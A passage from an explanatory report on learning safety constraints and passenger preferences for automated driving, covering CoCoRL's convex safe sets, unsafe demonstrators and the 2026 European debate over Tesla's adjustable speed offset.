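Tuning more than three parameters this way took an impractical number of rides. Theiner and colleagues therefore add answers from a virtual passenger, which always picks the setting closer to recorded human driving, and give those answers a much larger σ. If g(a) exceeds g(b) by 1, the probability of preferring a to b is 92 per cent with a σ of 0.5 but 56 per cent with a σ of 5, so a real passenger's answer easily outweighs a virtual one. In simulation the method learned faster and tried fewer unsuitable styles. But the virtual answers are based on how people drive, so for someone who wants a calmer ride, the search may start from the wrong settings and need her answers to correct it.

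The choice of adjustable terms can also exclude a cautious passenger. The controller by Mo and colleagues keeps the weight on collision risk fixed. Its cost for speed is ((25 − v)/25)², with v in metres per second, and the weight on this cost is always positive. A passenger who cares about acceleration or motion sickness can get a slower ride, but the formula cannot represent one who simply likes to go slowly. On an empty, straight road, her car would still tend towards 25 metres per second. The controller also learns from the passenger's measured emotions, but in the simulation these are generated from a formula. In a real car, according to the 2025 experiment with the pedestrian, facial emotion recognition would not detect that she felt unsafe.

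*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) argues that personalisation should extend to the constraints, because drivers perceive safety differently. It proposes treating each time a person takes over the controls as a sign that a constraint is wrong, and tightening or loosening it accordingly. Tightening is compatible with a shared limit, since a car that keeps a longer gap than the limit requires still satisfies it. A passenger's wish for extra caution can therefore count as style even when it concerns following distance. A constraint can be loosened only as far as the shared limit, and an impatient driver's takeover is not evidence that a shorter gap is safe.

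### A ride slower than any demonstration

These findings are a bigger problem for imitation than for CoCoRL. A car that copies its owner reproduces a style she may not want. CoCoRL uses her driving only as evidence of what is safe and receives the evaluation reward separately. However, its convergence theorem assumes that the demonstrators' rewards and the evaluation rewards follow the same distribution. This assumption fails if people want to be driven more cautiously than they drive, even when the passengers are the demonstrators themselves.

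More recordings would not necessarily help. Suppose speed is the only feature, drivers' mean speeds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and each person wants to be driven 0.1 slower than she drives. Passengers then want speeds between 0.3 and 0.7. However many people the developer records, the hull never extends below 0.4, so a quarter of the passengers cannot have the speed they want.

The same happens to a passenger in the three-driver example who wants a mean speed of 0.3 and no time at a short gap. The ride she wants would satisfy both true constraints, x ≤ 0.2 and y ≤ 0.8. But the slowest demonstrator, Ana, drives at 0.4, and the hull contains nothing slower. CoCoRL would therefore drive her at Ana's speed, which is safe but a third faster than she asked for.

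A developer could ask someone to drive at 0.3 and add the recording. CoCoRL requires only that a demonstration be safe, so the driver doesn't have to enjoy it. This avoids a problem that Basu and colleagues raise for imitation, that people may be unable to demonstrate the driving style they want as passengers.

### Extending the safe set downward

Assuming that less time at a short gap is never less safe made Dora's demonstration unnecessary, and a similar assumption about speed can replace a recording at 0.3. The following extension is an inference from the proof by Lindner and colleagues, not a result from their paper, and it has no experimental support. Suppose the developer knows that increasing certain features never lowers any cost, so that every φⱼ has a zero or positive weight on them. Call these features monotone. The extended set then permits a policy π if the hull contains some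 point p such that

fᵢ(π) ≤ pᵢ for every monotone feature i, and fᵢ(π) = pᵢ for every other feature.

Any such policy is safe, because for every cost j

Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π) ≤ φⱼ · p ≤ ξⱼ.

The first inequality follows from the assumption about the weights, and the second holds because every point in the hull is safe.

If both features in the example are monotone, the learner permits the passenger's point (0, 0.3) because it lies directly below Ana's. The triangle grows into a region with three upper limits: x ≤ 0.2, y ≤ 0.8 and y ≤ 1.1 − 3x. The first two are the true constraints, which the learner now recovers from three drivers. The third still reflects the drivers' habits, since nobody in the sample drove both fast and close. The original triangle covers 22 per cent of the area of the true safe set, and the extended region covers 91 per cent.

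A developer can compute the extended set by adding copies of each demonstration with some or all of the monotone features set to zero, then building the hull as before. Ben's point (0.2, 0.5) yields the copies (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0). With ten monotone features, each driver would need up to 1,024 points, so a planner that checks the inequalities directly would be more practical.

The assumption can fail for speed. If the true constraints included a minimum speed of 0.35, the extended set would permit an unsafe ride at 0.3, which the original hull forbids. A developer who is confident that any true minimum is at most 0.25, and that slower driving raises no other cost, can extend the set down to 0.25 but no further. This still allows the passenger to ride at 0.3.

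Features that count unsafe events, like the four in the intersection test, suit the extension better. With these features, plain CoCoRL can still reject a policy for being too safe. If every demonstrator spent at least 2 per cent of the drive too close to another car, a policy that spends 1 per cent lies outside the hull, but the extension accepts it. The extension also accepts a stationary car, which scores zero on all four features. Stopping is reasonable before an intersection but not in a motorway lane, so the developer would need another feature for obstructing traffic.

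Knowing the direction also reduces how much of the safe set is lost to recording errors. An uncertainty of 0.05 in each coordinate leaves almost nothing of the guaranteed hull, but if both features are monotone, the developer can subtract 0.05 from every coordinate and extend downward from the shifted points. The resulting set is safe as long as the true points lie within their margins, and it keeps 67 per cent of the extended set's area.

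## Speeding as a user setting: Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

A passenger who wants a slower ride than anyone has demonstrated seldom endangers other people. In 2026 European regulators had to deal with drivers who wanted to go faster. On 10 April the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. One of its settings let the driver choose by how much the car could exceed the speed limit.

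### A limit with an adjustable margin

Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. RDW examined it for more than a year and a half. It stresses that a car with this system is not self-driving, so the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take the wheel at once. The approval relies on an EU procedure for technology that does not fit the existing rules. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

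Two functions can take the car above the limit. With "contextual max speed", the car adapts to surrounding traffic when the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. With "speed offset", the driver sets a margin, originally up to 50 per cent above the detected limit. As Traficom explains, the car does not hold the higher speed continuously, as cruise control would, but the margin allows it to speed. (On Finnish motorways the car cannot exceed the maximum of 120 km/h.)

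Let L be the detected limit, u the driver's margin and U the largest margin that the maker and the regulator allow. Leaving contextual max speed aside, the car's speed v must satisfy

v ≤ (1 + u)L, with 0 ≤ u ≤ U.

A constraint stays the same when the reward changes. The driver can change u whenever she is in a hurry, so u is a preference, and the constraint on the car's speed is (1 + U)L. With U = 0.5, this constraint was 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The driver is still legally required to stay at 30 km/h, but the software did not enforce that limit.

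### Traffic flow, misread signs and responsibility

Traficom reports two reasons for the offset. The car may misread a limit and go too slowly for the road, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. The offset is a percentage of whatever limit the car detects, whereas cruise control holds one chosen speed. If a driver sets the offset on an open road and then turns into a residential street, the same percentage applies there. This difference weakens the argument that the offset should be allowed because any car can already exceed the limit under cruise control.

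Contextual max speed already serves both purposes when other cars are nearby. *Article 39*, Tesla's published case for the exemption, supports this function with a study of European test drives. In 680 moments when the car was above the detected limit, it was faster than the median of surrounding traffic only 12 times, and never faster than the fastest car. This is good evidence that the car blends in with traffic. But the study compares the car's speed with that of other drivers, so a car that matches them passes the test even if they are all 20 per cent over the limit. The study also does not cover a margin that the driver sets herself.

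Tesla's broader safety evidence also cannot show whether the system would be even safer without speeding, because it compares the system with manual driving. In North America, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The company acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

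The other defence is that the driver is in charge. Reuters, in a report carried by TimesLIVE, quotes an Estonian official who was concerned about speeding but said his country had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority likewise said that drivers must keep to the limits themselves. This makes the driver responsible for an offence, but speeding also makes supervision harder. A driver who needs a second and a half to get her hands on the wheel travels 12.5 metres in that time at 30 km/h and almost 19 metres at 45 km/h. Under firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car then needs another 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 11 metres from 45 km/h.

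The Swedish Transport Administration objected on principle to letting automated systems systematically exceed legal speed limits. In a letter of 30 April, which Reuters obtained through a freedom of information request, it wrote that this "risks undermining the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". It recommended a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, represents Sweden in the vote and was still working out its position in June.

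The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, complained in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that the system can help a driver speed "by design". In September, its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked the Commission and the member states to reject both the offset and contextual max speed.

### From 50 per cent to 10

Germany negotiated a compromise. On 6 October its transport minister announced that Tesla would limit the offset to 10 per cent, and promised to support a quick approval across the EU. RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), which includes a translation of RDW's text. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions, which RDW does not name, are off by default.

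The smaller margin does little for the argument about misread signs, as three invented cases show:

| Real limit (km/h) | Limit the car detects | Top speed with +50% | Top speed with +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| 100 | 80 | 120 | 88 |
| 30 | 50 | 75 | 55 |

In the second case, the driver could correct the error with the old margin but not with the new one, because 10 per cent makes up only for small errors at high speed, such as reading 110 as 100. In the third case, where the car mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone, any margin makes the error worse. The remaining argument for the offset is therefore mostly about traffic flow. With the reset, a driver who wants to speed at least has to choose it again on each trip.

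By early December, eleven countries had recognised the Dutch approval, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). A committee of national experts may decide for the whole EU on 15 December. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that a draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote". Approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. ETSC, cited by SicurAUTO.it, says it knows of no proposal that the committee has rejected under this procedure, and that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. Countries that have recognised the Dutch approval need not vote for EU-wide approval.

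If the committee votes against the approval, RDW must withdraw it within six months. If it votes in favour, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the technology too.

### Who decides what the limit is

In Europe, the law sets the speed limit L, the regulator and Tesla agree on the maximum offset U above it, and the driver picks an offset u. Sweden's Transport Administration wants U to be zero, which would make the detected limit a constraint on the car whenever the driver uses the system.

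In the United States, Tesla leaves less of the choice of speed to the driver. According to Just Auto, the system's five modes, Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, range from driving below the limit to exceeding it most aggressively. An earlier version let drivers enter their own margin. A writer at Electrek agrees that nobody wants a car doing exactly 50 when the traffic is doing 60, but he misses being able to tell the car how far over the limit he is comfortable going. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that an Electrek writer got a speeding ticket after his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 zone in Standard mode. He was liable for the speed, although he had chosen only the mode and Tesla had decided how the car would behave in it.

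Training data can also affect how fast the car drives. Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and says that it learns to understand traffic rules this way. This description is general and does not show that Tesla uses any of the constraint-learning methods discussed here. A system can learn a speed limit accurately from human driving only if the drivers keep to it. Traficom calls speeding "very common in Finland", so a system trained on recordings of ordinary Finnish drivers would probably learn a limit some way above the posted one.

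### One fast driver among four

CoCoRL assumes that every demonstrator is safe. Adding an unsafe driver to the three-driver example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Each driver is described by two numbers, the share of time at a short gap and the mean speed, whose true limits are 0.2 and 0.8. Ana is at (0, 0.4), Ben at (0.2, 0.5) and Cem at (0.1, 0.8). The fourth driver, Eve, is at (0.1, 1.0). She spends the same share of time at a short gap as Cem but always drives at maximum speed.

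For a passenger with the reward y − 2x, the best policy in the hull was Cem's, worth 0.6. Eve's is worth 0.8, so the optimiser now chooses it, and the car exceeds the true speed limit by a quarter. The optimiser correctly found the best policy in the hull, but Eve's policy should not have been there.

Eve also replaces Cem as a corner of the hull. His point now lies inside the triangle formed by Ana, Ben and Eve, so no linear reward that favours speed will lead to his drive. Only 13 per cent of the triangle's area lies above the speed limit. But with a reward of y − cx, where c ≥ 0 measures how much the passenger dislikes short gaps, the optimiser chooses Eve whenever c is below 6, whereas it chose Cem only when c was below 4. A passenger with c = 5 would have had Ana's slow ride before Eve joined the sample, but now rides at maximum speed.

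More generally, if all the corners of a hull are safe, so is everything inside it. One unsafe demonstrator therefore means that at least one corner is unsafe, and an optimiser of linear rewards picks corners. People usually break a limit to gain something, such as time, and many passengers want the same thing, so for them the drive that breaks the limit scores best.

A car that copied one of the four at random on each trip would have a mean speed of 0.675, which is within the limit. It would still speed on about one trip in four, whereas the optimiser speeds on every trip. Adding more safe drivers does not help, because adding points to a hull never shrinks it. Extending the safe set downward, on the assumption that less of a risky feature is never less safe, makes the problem worse because it would permit (0, 1.0), which is full speed with no time at a short gap and is worth 1.0 to the passenger.

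### Removing the unsafe drives

Filtering out demonstrations that break the speed limit is not enough to keep methods without CoCoRL's guarantee within it. Liu, Luo and colleagues filtered the demonstrations for their highway benchmark, using a limit they had set themselves, and most of the methods they tested still broke it often.

Filtering out individual trips can also backfire when a limit applies to an average. Suppose a third of Cem's trips are in dense traffic, at (0.3, 0.6), and the rest are on open roads, at (0, 0.9). His average is (0.1, 0.8), which satisfies both limits. Deleting every trip faster than 0.8 leaves only those in dense traffic, so the hull then includes (0.3, 0.6), which breaks the limit on short gaps. It is safer to keep or discard all of a driver's trips together, based on whether her averages satisfy every known limit.

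A developer who does not know the limit might discard the fastest driver as an outlier. This works if Eve is in the sample, but otherwise it removes Cem and lowers the passenger's best return from 0.6 to 0.4. It also fails if half the drivers speed, because speeders are then not outliers.

Another option is to choose the demonstrators in advance. Tesla reports that trained operators have manually driven about two million miles in Europe to collect training data. Professional drivers can be told to obey speed limits, but then the constraint comes from their instructions, and the recordings only contain examples of drivers following it.

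### Taking the speed limit from the law

A developer can also specify the speed limit beforehand and learn only the rest, but the form of the constraint matters. Suppose she keeps Eve's demonstration and requires that mean speed not exceed 0.8. The best permitted point for the reward y − 2x is now about (0.067, 0.8), with a reward of 0.67. One way to reach it is to drive like Eve on two trips out of three and like Ana on the third. This satisfies the constraint on average, but the car still goes at full speed most of the time, and a legal speed limit applies at every moment of every trip.

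A posted limit applies at every moment, so the developer should add a feature for time spent above it, with a threshold of zero. Suppose Eve sometimes exceeds the limit and Ana, Ben and Cem never do. As with collisions, an average of the drivers meets the threshold only if it gives Eve no weight. The permitted set is then the old triangle, and the best return is Cem's 0.6. A legal constraint with a threshold of zero has the same effect as removing every driver who ever speeds. If everyone in the recordings speeds now and then, no policy in the hull meets the constraint. The developer then has to allow some speeding, find better demonstrators or assume that less speeding is never less safe.

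The law is a good source for this constraint because it sets a number that does not depend on how people drive. It is less useful for limits such as the gap when merging, which no single number captures. The car also has to read the speed limit correctly. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, the safety driver intervened in 68 of 3,539 encounters with digital speed signs, or about 2 per cent. Map data can catch some errors, but a temporary limit at roadworks may be missing from the map.

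### Tolerating a few bad demonstrators

Some methods can learn from imperfect demonstrations. In the robot test by Liu, Luo and colleagues, the maximum-likelihood method performed best when some demonstrations broke the rule, but not when most did. Kim and colleagues' robot stayed about as safe as its experts when their actions contained random noise, but this is a milder test than Eve's speeding, which is systematic. A guarantee that the robot will be as safe as its expert is also of little use if the expert speeds as Eve does.

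The convex safe set can tolerate a known number of unsafe drivers if it is made stricter. The following rule is inferred from the proof by Lindner and colleagues, who did not test it. Suppose that at most m of k drivers are unsafe. The learner permits a policy only if it lies in the hull of every group of k − m drivers. At least one of these groups contains only safe drivers, so any permitted policy lies in a safe hull, and the learner does not need to know which group that is.

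With Ana, Ben, Cem and Eve, and m = 1, there are four groups of three. Their triangles share only one point, (0.1, 0.8), which is Cem's. The passenger gets 0.6, as she would have without Eve, but the learner no longer permits Ana's slow ride, because no other driver supports it.

With d features, Helly's theorem guarantees that at least one point remains as long as (d + 1)m is less than k. For 200 drivers and four features, m can be as high as 39. If 1 per cent of all drivers were unsafe, a random sample of 200 would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing more than five of them, so m = 5 would be a reasonable choice. But there are about 2.5 billion ways to leave out five of 200 drivers, so a planner would need a way to avoid checking them all. When most drivers speed, no safe value of m leaves a usable set. Nothing in the recordings then indicates which group is lawful, so the limit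 has to come from another source.

### What owners' interventions would teach

In July 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that cars would gradually remember what their drivers do and adapt to each person's preferences. *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了* (赵, 2026) reports that he was replying to an owner whose car kept leaving the carpool or fast lane too early. In June he had said that future versions would remember where owners like to park. Tesla has given no release date and has not said whether two people who share a car would have separate profiles. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ points out that it is also unclear how far the system would filter out dangerous habits such as speeding.

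An intervention is more informative than an ordinary recording because it shows both what the car was doing and what the owner wanted instead. It is like asking her which of two rides she prefers, except that she answers only when she cares enough to act. If the car drives at 33 in a 30 zone and she doesn't intervene, she may like that speed or she may not have noticed it.

The direction of an intervention also matters. An owner who brakes before a school crossing gives up time, and if owners who are otherwise in a hurry do the same, that is some evidence of a limit they all respect. An owner who accelerates shows only what she wants, and if a thousand owners accelerate past the same sign, that shows only that many of them want to go faster there. A developer could use such data to choose u, but using it to choose U would be a mistake.

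Whether a car should follow even the request that prompted Musk's reply, to stay in a clear fast lane, depends on local rules. This is a harmless preference on some roads, but in much of Europe drivers must move back to the right after overtaking. A car that learned the habit in one country would need to stop when it entered a country that forbids it.
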